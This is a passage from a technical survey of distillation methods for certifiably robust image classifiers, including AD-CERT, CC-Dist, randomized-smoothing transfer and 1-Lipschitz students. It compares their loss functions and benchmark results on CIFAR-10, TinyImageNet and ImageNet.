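Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, objected that such methods trust the teacher too much. As the student becomes more robust, the attacks on it become harder, and they found that the teacher classified fewer and fewer of the student's attacked images correctly. Their introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) adds a term that ties the student's answer on the attacked image to its own answer on the clean one. With the label term switched off and T = 1, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the version built on ARD is

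IAD: KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + (1 − q) KL(P_student(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv))

The trust weight q is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class at x_adv, raised to the power 0.1. The new term has a weight of only 0.07 when that probability is 0.5, and 0.37 when it is 0.01. The effect was correspondingly small. For a ResNet-18 student with an adversarially trained teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.05% with ARD to 48.66%, while standard accuracy fell by about a point. The objection also applies less to ARD than to methods that run the teacher on attacked images, because ARD takes its targets from the clean image, so they do not get worse during training.

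Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), by Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removes the correct label altogether:

RSLAD: (1 − λ) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x)) + λ KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv))

RSLAD also changes the attack, which searches for the point where the student's probabilities differ most from the teacher's probabilities on the clean input. With a ResNet-18 student and a larger teacher, RSLAD reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 49.19% for ARD. Longer training explains part of this difference, since ARD reached 49.70% when it was also trained for 300 epochs. The new attack alone raised that to 50.35% and the new training loss alone raised it to 49.94%, so combining the two changes improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains.

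Goldblum and colleagues had tried and rejected both a clean KL term and a KL-based attack, so the benefit probably depends on the setup. For instance, they used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, whereas Zi and colleagues used 1. Zi and colleagues also found that the student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to a point and then fell, which fits De Palma's experience with a larger teacher.

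Later methods make more use of the teacher. AdaAD uses it to search for the attacked image, and *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) also distils information about the teacher's gradients. None of these losses contains IBP bounds, so the students are probably as hard to verify as other adversarially trained networks.

### The AD-CERT loss

Melis and colleagues combine ARD's distillation term with the IBP loss:

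AD-CERT: (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_ver

This is MTL-IBP with L_adv replaced by the KL term at a temperature of 1. If the teacher gave the correct class a probability of 1, the KL term would equal L_adv and the two methods would be identical.

An adversarially trained teacher classifies concrete images well, including attacked ones, but its bounds are not useful. Melis and colleagues therefore use it only at the attacked image and leave verifiability to L_ver, which depends only on the student's bounds and the correct label. In CC-Dist, the teacher's features are also the target for the student's mixed intervals. If the student can't easily match those features while keeping its bounds tight, imitation and verifiability may conflict within a single term. AD-CERT is also simpler to tune, since α sets the teacher's weight and there is no separate β.

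The teacher term has to use attacked images here, because without L_adv it is the only part of the loss that trains the student on them. Melis and colleagues checked this by training CNN-7 students on CIFAR-10 without any bounds. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. A student that matched its probabilities on clean images had 30.72%, and a student that matched them on attacked images had 73.62%. At 8/255, the student that used clean images had 0.52%, while the one that used attacked images had 41.64%, within a percentage point of its teacher. De Palma's students could match features on clean images with little harm only because the CC-IBP loss already included an attack.

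### One training step

The teacher and student are both CNN-7 networks. The student gets the usual initialisation and gradual increase in radius, and α increases with the radius. As in CC-Dist, each update begins with an attack on the student, which gives x_adv, and an IBP pass, which gives z_low. The attack takes eight steps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and one step at 8/255. The update then continues as follows.

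1. The teacher computes its class probabilities on the clean image, the student computes its own on x_adv, and the KL divergence compares them.
2. The cross-entropy of the lower bounds with the correct label gives L_ver.
3. The optimiser lowers the weighted sum by changing the student's weights.

Compared with MTL-IBP, this adds one forward pass through the teacher. Training took about 7 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 25 hours on TinyImageNet, using part of an A100 processor. Certifying the CIFAR-10 network took another three days.

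The final α is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet, the same values De Palma used for CC-Dist. The teacher term therefore has 99% of the weight on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and half of it at 8/255.

On two benchmarks, the loss that Melis and colleagues really minimised has a further term. Their code builds on the library of Mao and colleagues, where the total loss, apart from regularisation, is

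(1 − w_rob) L(f(x), y) + w_rob L_rob

L_rob is the loss of whichever certified training method is in use, here AD-CERT. The weight w_rob is 1 on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 on TinyImageNet and 0.7 on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. In those two cases the student also learns the correct labels of clean images directly.

### Soft labels in place of the correct class

Proposition 3.1 of Melis and colleagues states that, for a fixed attacked image, the teacher term is equivalent to adversarial training with soft labels. The proof splits the KL divergence in two:

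KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) = −Σ p_teacher · ln p_student + Σ p_teacher · ln p_teacher

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. The second does not depend on the student, so it does not affect the gradients. For each class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's.

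Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the student's probabilities at the attacked image are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the correct label as the target, they would be −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training on either target raises the first score and lowers the others, but the teacher's target changes them at most half as strongly and stops raising the first score once the student's probability for that class reaches 0.7.

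The attacked image changes whenever the student's weights change, but ordinary adversarial training also treats it as fixed when computing gradients, so this condition is a minor limitation. A bigger one is that the same identity holds for any KL distillation from a fixed teacher. The identity shows that AD-CERT is still recognisably related to MTL-IBP, but it is not evidence that soft labels are better targets.

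Lemma 3.3 offers such a reason. With the correct label as the target, L_adv approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit, so training always rewards a larger margin. The soft-label loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, which happens at a finite margin between any two classes i and j:

target margin = ln(p_teacher,i / p_teacher,j)

In the example, the correct class should beat the second by ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 and the third by ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that the loss is smoother as a result, and that this may help certified training.

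Soft labels plausibly help because scaling up the student's last layer stops lowering the loss once the student's margins have reached the teacher's. Doubling all the weights and biases in that layer doubles both the margins and their IBP bounds. This lowers L_adv wherever the student is already right, but no bound changes from negative to positive, so the student is no closer to a proof.

Melis and colleagues also prove that the student classifies the attacked image x_adv correctly if the teacher classifies the clean image correctly and each of the student's scores at x_adv differs from the teacher's corresponding score on the clean image by less than half the teacher's smallest margin. In the example, half the smallest margin is about 0.63. The result covers only the point that the attack found, and only L_ver accounts for the rest of the box.

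### Where the argument is weaker

The finite target belongs to the teacher term alone. L_ver still uses the correct label, so it has no finite optimum and always favours larger lower bounds. How much this matters depends on α. Suppose for simplicity that the bounds are exact, so that z_low equals the margins at the attacked image. The two terms then act like a single soft label, an average of the teacher's probabilities and the correct label with weights 1 − α and α. For the teacher in the example, the combined targets are:

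| α | Combined target probabilities | Target margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.25 and 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.703, 0.198, 0.099 | 1.27 and 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 2.14 and 2.83 |

Loose bounds somewhat strengthen the pull towards larger margins. Even so, the teacher's targets stay almost unchanged at the settings for 2/255 and TinyImageNet, though they change much more at 8/255. If the lemma explains the benefit of AD-CERT, that benefit should be larger at the small radii.

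The teacher's mistakes are another concern, because the KL term trains the student to repeat them. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and a wrong class 0.7, the target margin between them is −1.25. At α = 0.01, L_ver has little weight to counteract this. IAD was designed partly for this case, and CC-Dist limits the damage because its classification loss always uses the correct label. The CIFAR-10 teacher for 2/255 misclassifies 11% of the evaluation images, and the TinyImageNet teacher misclassifies more than half. Both are presumably more accurate on their training images, which are the ones that matter for distillation, so the practical harm may be small.

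The teacher term is also not a true lower bound on the worst-case loss. Take the same teacher, with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a student that has 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 at the attacked image. The student is confidently right, and L_adv is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. The KL term is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.98) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.59

If the attack has found the worst point in the box, L\* is also 0.02, and the supposed lower bound is almost thirty times as large. This bound may also exceed L_ver, and then the mixed loss falls as α grows. AD-CERT therefore does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, which CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR satisfy.

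Melis and colleagues accept this, calling the teacher term a surrogate and the change "an intentional relaxation" made to improve the adversarial part of the loss while leaving the IBP part as it was. Their reply is reasonable. Certification happens after training and does not depend on the training loss, so no guarantee is lost. De Palma and colleagues had already shown experimentally in 2023 that the best losses can lie above or below the worst case. AD-CERT also gives up certified accuracy for standard accuracy as α falls, much as the earlier mixed losses do. But if the term is not a bound, the theory of mixed losses cannot justify it, and the case for AD-CERT has to rest on its results.

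### Results against methods without a teacher

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the comparison on all five benchmarks, although CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy on the three where both appear. For each benchmark, the table compares AD-CERT with the undistilled ReLU method that has the best certified accuracy (figures in per cent). On MNIST, that method is TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

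| Benchmark | Best undistilled method | Standard, undistilled | Standard, AD-CERT | Certified, undistilled | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16 | 99.25 | 98.52 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56 | 98.85 | 93.95 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 79.21 | 64.41 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 53.69 | 35.41 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 40.06 | 27.73 | 28.19 |

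The certified gains on MNIST are 0.01 and 0.03 points, or one and three images out of 10,000, which is too few to be evidence of an improvement. The gains on the other benchmarks, between 0.43 and 0.67 points, are large enough to be interesting, but every AD-CERT entry in the table is a single run.

Melis and colleagues took the figures for the undistilled methods from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues instead of rerunning those methods. Both groups used the same training library, but Mao and colleagues verified their networks with MN-BaB, and Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. On all five benchmarks, the share of images that withstood the attacks but that MN-BaB could not certify is larger than AD-CERT's lead. At 8/255, for example, the MTL-IBP network withstood attacks on 36.02% of images, so a perfect verifier might have certified up to 0.61 points more than the table shows, while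 AD-CERT leads by 0.43 points. The verifier is unlikely to explain the whole difference on every benchmark, but that remains possible given the quoted figures.

The four-point gain in standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, which looks like the most impressive result, cannot be attributed entirely to the teacher, because Melis and colleagues also lowered α, raised w_rob and doubled the width of the attack region. De Palma's CC-IBP network, with a small α and no teacher, had slightly higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT on the same dataset, though lower certified accuracy. The certified gain also depends on tuning. In a run with w_rob at 0.7, the value Mao and colleagues had used for MTL-IBP, AD-CERT reached 41.38% standard accuracy and 27.68% certified accuracy, the latter slightly below MTL-IBP's.

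The best evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues trained both AD-CERT and MTL-IBP with three random seeds. Average certified accuracy was 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, with spreads of 0.15 and 0.90 points. The MTL-IBP results varied too much to tell from three seeds whether this difference is real. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.75% for AD-CERT and 35.42% for MTL-IBP, with spreads of 0.07 and 0.30 points, so this gain is clearly more than noise. Standard accuracy was about the same. At this radius, then, soft labels made the student more resistant to attacks and probably raised the share of images a verifier could certify.

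A single run of CC-IBP in the same library also did worse than AD-CERT, with 34.80% certified accuracy against 35.85%. But De Palma's own CC-IBP network reached 35.42% at this radius, so more than half of AD-CERT's lead may come from a weak baseline.

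## Teachers for networks certified by smoothing or by Lipschitz bounds

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both need IBP bounds in the training loss to keep the student verifiable. Randomized smoothing instead derives its certificates from random noise added to the input, and Lipschitz-bounded networks derive theirs from an architecture that limits how fast the outputs can change. A student of either kind can therefore imitate its teacher through an ordinary distillation loss and still have a certificate.

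Most of this work measures a perturbation by its Euclidean (ℓ2) length. The boxes in the earlier sections limit the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞), so the radii are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, the corners of a box of radius ε lie √3072·ε, or about 55ε, from its centre. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 0.435 to cover the whole box at 2/255, and at least 1.74 to cover the box at 8/255.

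### Certificates from noise

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

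R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Nobody has to compute bounds on the network, but the probabilities have to be estimated from many noisy copies of each image. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, this makes predictions expensive, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The formula is valid for every base classifier, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that useful radii require a base classifier trained to cope with noise.

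### Certificates from the architecture

A network is L-Lipschitz if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its input. If F_y is the highest class score, the prediction cannot change within the radius

R = (F_y − max F_j) / (2^(1/q) L), over all other classes j

For ℓ2 perturbations 2^(1/q) is √2, and for ℓ∞ perturbations it is 2. A margin of 0.7 with L = 1 gives a radius of about 0.49 in ℓ2 and 0.35 in ℓ∞. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid L for an ordinary feed-forward network, but this L is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from 1-Lipschitz layers, so that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. In ℓ2, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1, and ReLU is 1-Lipschitz without modification. Some methods compute the weights from free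 parameters with a formula that always gives a matrix meeting this condition, while others use an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal. One forward pass is then enough to certify an image. The radius can still be tiny, so training usually encourages large margins, for example with a hinge loss that is zero once the margin exceeds √2·ε.

### Copying a smoothed classifier to save time

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, use distillation to make certified training cheaper. The best training methods for smoothing are slow. On a ResNet110, SmoothMix, which trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, takes about 5 times as long as ordinary training, and two older methods, MACER and SmoothAdv, take 21 and 46 times as long. Vaishnavi and colleagues pay this cost once, for a teacher. Their method, Certified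 Robustness Transfer (CRT), then trains each new student to copy the teacher's class probabilities under Gaussian noise η:

CRT: ‖P_teacher(x + η) − P_student(x + η)‖, averaged over the batch

Both networks receive the same noisy image. The loss contains no correct label, attack or bound, so each update needs little more computation than ordinary training plus a forward pass through the teacher. The main difference from CC-Dist and AD-CERT is that the teacher is already certifiably robust, so the student only has to reproduce that property.

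The theoretical argument for transfer has four steps.

1. The certified radius grows with the probability that the base classifier predicts the correct class y under noise.
2. Training cannot differentiate a count of predictions, so it uses the average softmax probability of y under noise instead.
3. The teacher's average probability is never negative, so the student's average is at least −E[p_teacher,y − p_student,y]. Closing the gap to the teacher raises this lower bound.
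4. The student must also rank y first under noise. It will do so if the teacher does and the student matches all of the teacher's class probabilities closely enough.

The third step proves less than it seems to. If the teacher averages 0.90 and the student 0.85, the bound only guarantees that the student's average is at least −0.05, which is true of any probability. A simpler and better argument is that a student whose average is within 0.05 of the teacher's 0.90 must average at least 0.85, so a student close to a teacher with a high probability also has a high probability. This also shows the limit of the method, since a student that copied the teacher perfectly would only match the teacher's radius.

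On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues used a ResNet110 teacher trained with SmoothMix and students of three newer architectures. They mainly report the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. The table gives this radius at σ = 0.25 for the students and for the same architectures trained without a teacher. "Noise only" means ordinary training on noisy images, and "SmoothMix, adjusted" means SmoothMix with the learning schedule and batch size of CRT.

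| Network | Noise only | SmoothMix | SmoothMix, adjusted | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 0.474 | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| DLA | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| RegNetX | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

CRT took 3.4 to 4.8 hours to train each student, and SmoothMix took 15 to 45. For all three networks together, CRT took under 12 hours instead of 96, which made it about eight times faster. Training the teacher took another 19 hours, which reduces the speedup to a factor of about three unless a laboratory already has a suitable network from an earlier project. Vaishnavi and colleagues also tested CRT without an existing teacher, by first training a small ResNet20 to teach a ResNet110. CRT then halved the total time, and the average radius fell slightly, from 0.550 to 0.540.

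The evidence that CRT's students outperform SmoothMix is weaker than the evidence that CRT saves time. Adjusting SmoothMix's schedule removes the students' lead for DLA and reduces it by about a third for the other two networks. The comparison with noise-only training is more informative, because that method takes almost as little time as CRT. The students' average radius is 0.03 to 0.08 larger, but their standard accuracy is two to four points lower. Their standard accuracy differs from that of adjusted SmoothMix by less than a point. CRT therefore recovers little or none of the accuracy lost in training these networks for certification. The exception is a vision transformer, which SmoothMix trained poorly. At σ = 0.5, training it to copy the ResNet110 raised its standard accuracy from 50.56% to 60.64% and its average radius from 0.515 to 0.653.

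*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises the measure. One reason for caution is that, by the radius formula for two classes, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78 on an image that the classifier could barely decide. Vaishnavi and colleagues' conclusions on CIFAR-10 still seem to hold, because their students also have higher certified accuracy than the original SmoothMix networks at fixed radii. At a radius of 0.5, for instance, the RegNetX student reaches 59.36%, against 56.36% with SmoothMix.

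That figure allows a rough comparison with the IBP-based students. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers the ℓ∞ box at 2/255, so the RegNetX student has certified accuracy of at least 59.36% there, with 77.89% standard accuracy. AD-CERT has 65.08% certified and 79.21% standard accuracy, with a much shallower network and a certificate that does not depend on sampling. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. Every CRT student certifies less than 19% of images at 1.75, while AD-CERT certifies about twice that share at 8/255. Smoothing is strong against ℓ2 perturbations, but converting its certificates to ℓ∞ loses much of that strength.

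Experiments on ImageNet show the teacher's limits. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained ResNet18 teachers with three methods and distilled each into a larger ResNet50, using σ = 0.5 and testing on 500 images. They also distilled a ResNet50 into a RegNetX-4.0G.

| Teacher and method | Teacher's radius | Student's radius, CRT | Student's radius, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
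| ResNet18, MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| ResNet18, SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| ResNet50, SmoothMix | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.877 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that CRT remains effective, and the students match their teachers. But the students fall 10% to 17% short of the same networks trained directly. Matching the teacher's outputs does not require the larger student's extra capacity. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the best possible certificate, though it may be acceptable to someone who has to retrain often.

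Vaishnavi and colleagues found that a teacher trained for deterministic certificates did not help. The teacher, trained with CROWN-IBP, had an average certified radius of only 0.064 under smoothing, and its student reached 0.065. They attribute this to deterministic training being stricter, since it requires the correct class at every point in the region, while smoothing requires it only with high probability. Noise at σ = 0.25 also changes pixels far more than the perturbations usual in IBP training, so the teacher may have done poorly because it was not trained on such images.

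In a related workshop paper, *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues asked whether distillation can shrink a certifiably robust network without losing its robustness. According to De Palma, their loss adds the correct label to the comparison of probabilities under noise. Here too, the certifiable robustness comes from the teacher.

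### Distilling a fragile metric into a 1-Lipschitz network

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of a standard teacher with a certifiable student. It deals with perceptual similarity metrics, which measure how different two images look to people. The main teacher, DreamSim, combines the features of three large vision transformers (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one embedding vector per image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The test data, NIGHT, contain triplets of a reference image and two variations, with human judgements of which variation looks closer to the reference. DreamSim agrees with people on 96.16% of triplets. Agreement falls to 46.27% when an attack changes the reference image by an ℓ2 length of 0.5, and to below 1% at a length of 2.

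Ghazanfari and colleagues train the student in two stages.

1. A network of 27 1-Lipschitz layers learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings on ImageNet images, without labels. It also sees versions with altered colours, so that it relies less on colour.
2. The network is extended with a step that scales embeddings to length 1, and training continues on NIGHT with a hinge loss that rewards clear decisions between the two variations.

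The teacher contributes only its outputs on ordinary images, and neither stage uses an attack or a bound. The student's architecture prevents it from copying the teacher's fragility. Suppose two images are 0.5 apart and the teacher puts their embeddings 0.9 apart. A 1-Lipschitz student can put them at most 0.5 apart, so however long it trains, its errors on the two images must add up to at least 0.4. An IBP-based student has no such hard limit, so only the loss discourages it from copying the teacher's fragility.

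The certificate covers the student's decision about which variation is closer, when an attacker may change the reference image but not the variations. Write M for the difference between the two distances. Because all embeddings have length 1, M equals the inner product of the reference's embedding with the difference between the variations' embeddings. A perturbation of length ε moves the reference's embedding by at most ε, so it changes M by at most ε‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, where f(x₀) and f(x₁) are the embeddings of the variations. The certified radius is therefore

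R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

If M is 0.1 and the variations' embeddings are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. The general Lipschitz formula would divide M by 2 instead and give only 0.05. Ghazanfari and colleagues also prove that a perturbation of length ε changes the distance between any two images by at most ε. Both guarantees apply only to the student, and DreamSim remains as vulnerable to attack as before.

The student's best version agrees with people on 85.58% of the unperturbed triplets, 10.58 points below DreamSim, and makes almost four times as many errors. Its certified score is 62.88% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), but only 11.18% at 108/255 (about 0.42). A larger margin in the hinge loss raises these scores to 66.39% and 23.46% but lowers agreement on unperturbed triplets to 82.89%. Part of the drop in accuracy presumably comes from replacing three transformers with one convolutional network,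 and the experiments do not separate this from the effect of the Lipschitz constraint. They also do not include a 1-Lipschitz network trained without a teacher, so how much the teacher contributes is unknown.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also distilled two of DreamSim's components separately. With the larger hinge margin, the results are as follows (in per cent).

| Teacher | Teacher, unperturbed | Teacher, attack of length 0.5 | Student, unperturbed | Student, certified at 36/255 |
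|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 94.52 | 81.91 | 81.96 | 66.28 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.45 | 72.31 | 81.30 | 64.80 |
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 82.89 | 66.39 |

DINO resists this attack far better than DreamSim, but their students have almost the same certified score. This is weak evidence, from only three teachers, that a student whose architecture enforces robustness does not need a robust teacher. With the smaller hinge margin, the student still agrees with people on 82.89% of triplets under an attack of length 0.5, but its certified score is only 11.18% even at the smaller length of 0.42. Either the attack misses many harmful perturbations or the bound is loose.

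### From the student back to the teacher

Distillation can also help certify the teacher. Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, distil a teacher that is too large to verify into a small student, training the student to match the teacher's gradients as well. They assume that a verifier can prove the student globally robust, meaning robust across the input space and not just around given test images. They then derive how many samples the distillation needs for the guarantee to carry over to the teacher. The teacher's guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), so it allows a small chance of failure and a small share of exceptions.

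This use of distillation is different because the student serves as evidence about the teacher and does not need to be deployed. The approach requires a student small enough to verify but close enough to a large teacher to stand in for it, which is hard to achieve. The group's later paper, *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025), presents a method that needs no student. The method checks local robustness at a sample of points and derives a probabilistic global guarantee from the results. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

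### The missing experiment with ℓ∞ classifiers

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to distil a classifier into a 1-Lipschitz student, for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations, or to extend the 2022 experiments on smoothed students. Recent progress on Lipschitz classifiers has come from other sources. For example, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved ℓ2 certified accuracy on ImageNet with a new optimiser and a new architecture, which it scaled to between one and two billion parameters.

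De Palma suggests distillation into Lipschitz networks as future work because of the weak result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best result comes from SortNet, an ℓ∞ Lipschitz network. He suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at that radius that no teacher could remove.

The existing losses would need some adjustment. Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and gives a picture of a dog the reverse. To match both, the student's cat score minus its dog score has to change by 2.5 between the pictures. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, this difference can change by at most twice the distance between the images, which is at most 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The limit is therefore 2, and the student cannot match both targets with AD-CERT's temperature of 1. Dividing the student's scores by a smaller temperature would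 let it match them, and Brau and colleagues describe a loss for Lipschitz networks that already includes such a temperature.

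## Why the two studies disagree on features and soft labels

De Palma tested a version of the approach used by Melis and colleagues, they tested his, and each side got better results with its own. When De Palma matched class scores instead of features, his student networks had lower certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained their own CC-Dist networks and certified far fewer images with them than with AD-CERT. But these CC-Dist networks were also much harder to certify than De Palma's, which accounts for most of the reported difference.

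### Three losses in one codebase

Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT, CC-Dist and a new method, RSLAD-CERT, in the library of Mao and colleagues. On each benchmark, all three methods had the same teacher, settings and verifier. RSLAD-CERT is AD-CERT with the RSLAD loss as its teacher term, so the student also matches the teacher's probabilities on the clean image:

RSLAD-CERT: (1 − α) L_RSLAD + α L_ver

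The results are as follows, in per cent, with AA for accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard | AA | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87 | 68.27 | 64.36 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95 | 36.50 | 35.19 |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
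| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39 | 30.90 | 27.14 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

On average, CC-Dist has 1.69 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT but 3.52 points less certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues cite the largest difference in certified accuracy, 5.40 points at 2/255, in their abstract as the advantage of soft labels over features. RSLAD-CERT is much closer to AD-CERT, with 0.38 points more standard accuracy and 0.60 points less certified accuracy. The extra term on clean images therefore seems to do slight harm, though differences this small could change with another run.

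At the two small radii, CC-Dist withstands AutoAttack on more images than AD-CERT does, but the verifier leaves many of them undecided. On the CC-Dist network at 2/255, 10.17% of the evaluation images survive the attack without being certified, compared with 3.18% for AD-CERT. CC-Dist might therefore be robust on more images than AD-CERT or on fewer. The AD-CERT networks in this table are still the better choice for anyone who needs a proof, but the results do not show that feature matching makes a student less robust.

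Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist is more heavily regularised because it uses attacks and IBP bounds in the distillation term and then adds a second expressive loss, CC-IBP. They infer that making a distillation loss expressive may not help certification, and they prefer AD-CERT's simpler and smoother teacher term. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and it fits the results poorly. More regularisation from IBP bounds normally lowers standard accuracy and makes a network easier to verify, but here CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy and is harder to verify. At the small radii, α is 0.01 or less, so the distillation term barely penalises wide intervals, and too little regularisation from IBP bounds seems a more likely problem than too much.

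CC-Dist and AD-CERT also differ in more than where they match the student to the teacher. CC-Dist trains on the correct label at the attacked image, and AD-CERT does not. That choice, rather than the use of features, could explain some of the difference in their results.

### Matching class scores or earlier features

De Palma's version with class scores keeps the CC-IBP loss and adds a KL term between the student's mixed margins and the teacher's margins, at a temperature of 20. He tried several values of β but kept the teacher and the other settings he had chosen for CC-Dist. In a separate test at 2/255, he moved the feature matching one layer earlier, to the activations before the penultimate linear layer, and retuned β.

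| What the student matches | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last features (CC-Dist) | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| Class scores | 80.61 | 63.65 | 54.76 | 35.20 |
| Earlier features | 80.84 | 63.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Nothing (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 | 54.46 | 35.42 |

At 2/255, matching class scores gave about half of CC-Dist's gain in standard accuracy and almost none of its gain in certified accuracy. Matching earlier features raised standard accuracy by 1.33 points but left certified accuracy slightly below CC-IBP's. De Palma attributes this to weaker coupling between student and teacher, since more of the network then learns from the CC-IBP loss alone.

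These are single runs. De Palma's six repetitions of CC-Dist suggest that certified accuracy at 2/255 varies between runs by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the deficits of 0.95 and 1.49 points are probably real. At 8/255 the variation is about twice as large, so a deficit of 0.32 points could easily be chance.

The test with class scores is limited evidence about AD-CERT, because its attack term still uses the correct label and it brings IBP bounds into the comparison with the teacher, which AD-CERT deliberately avoids. The temperatures also differ. At T = 20, a margin of 5 between two classes gives probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, but at AD-CERT's temperature of 1 it gives 0.993 and 0.007. The flat probabilities at T = 20 make the KL term behave almost like a squared distance between the two networks' scores, so the scores of very unlikely classes count about as much as those of likely ones.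 De Palma has in effect tested feature matching with the ten class scores as features, and his result does not contradict the case for soft labels.

### The replication gap

On two of the three benchmarks, CC-Dist's certified accuracy is far lower in the comparison than in the original result. The table gives De Palma's averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals, and the single runs from the comparison. Certified accuracy is in per cent, and differences are in percentage points.

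| Benchmark | CC-Dist, original | CC-Dist, comparison | Shortfall | AD-CERT's lead in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.43 ± 0.24 | 59.80 | 4.63 | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.05 ± 0.50 | 34.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.61 ± 0.21 | 23.57 | 4.04 | 4.11 |

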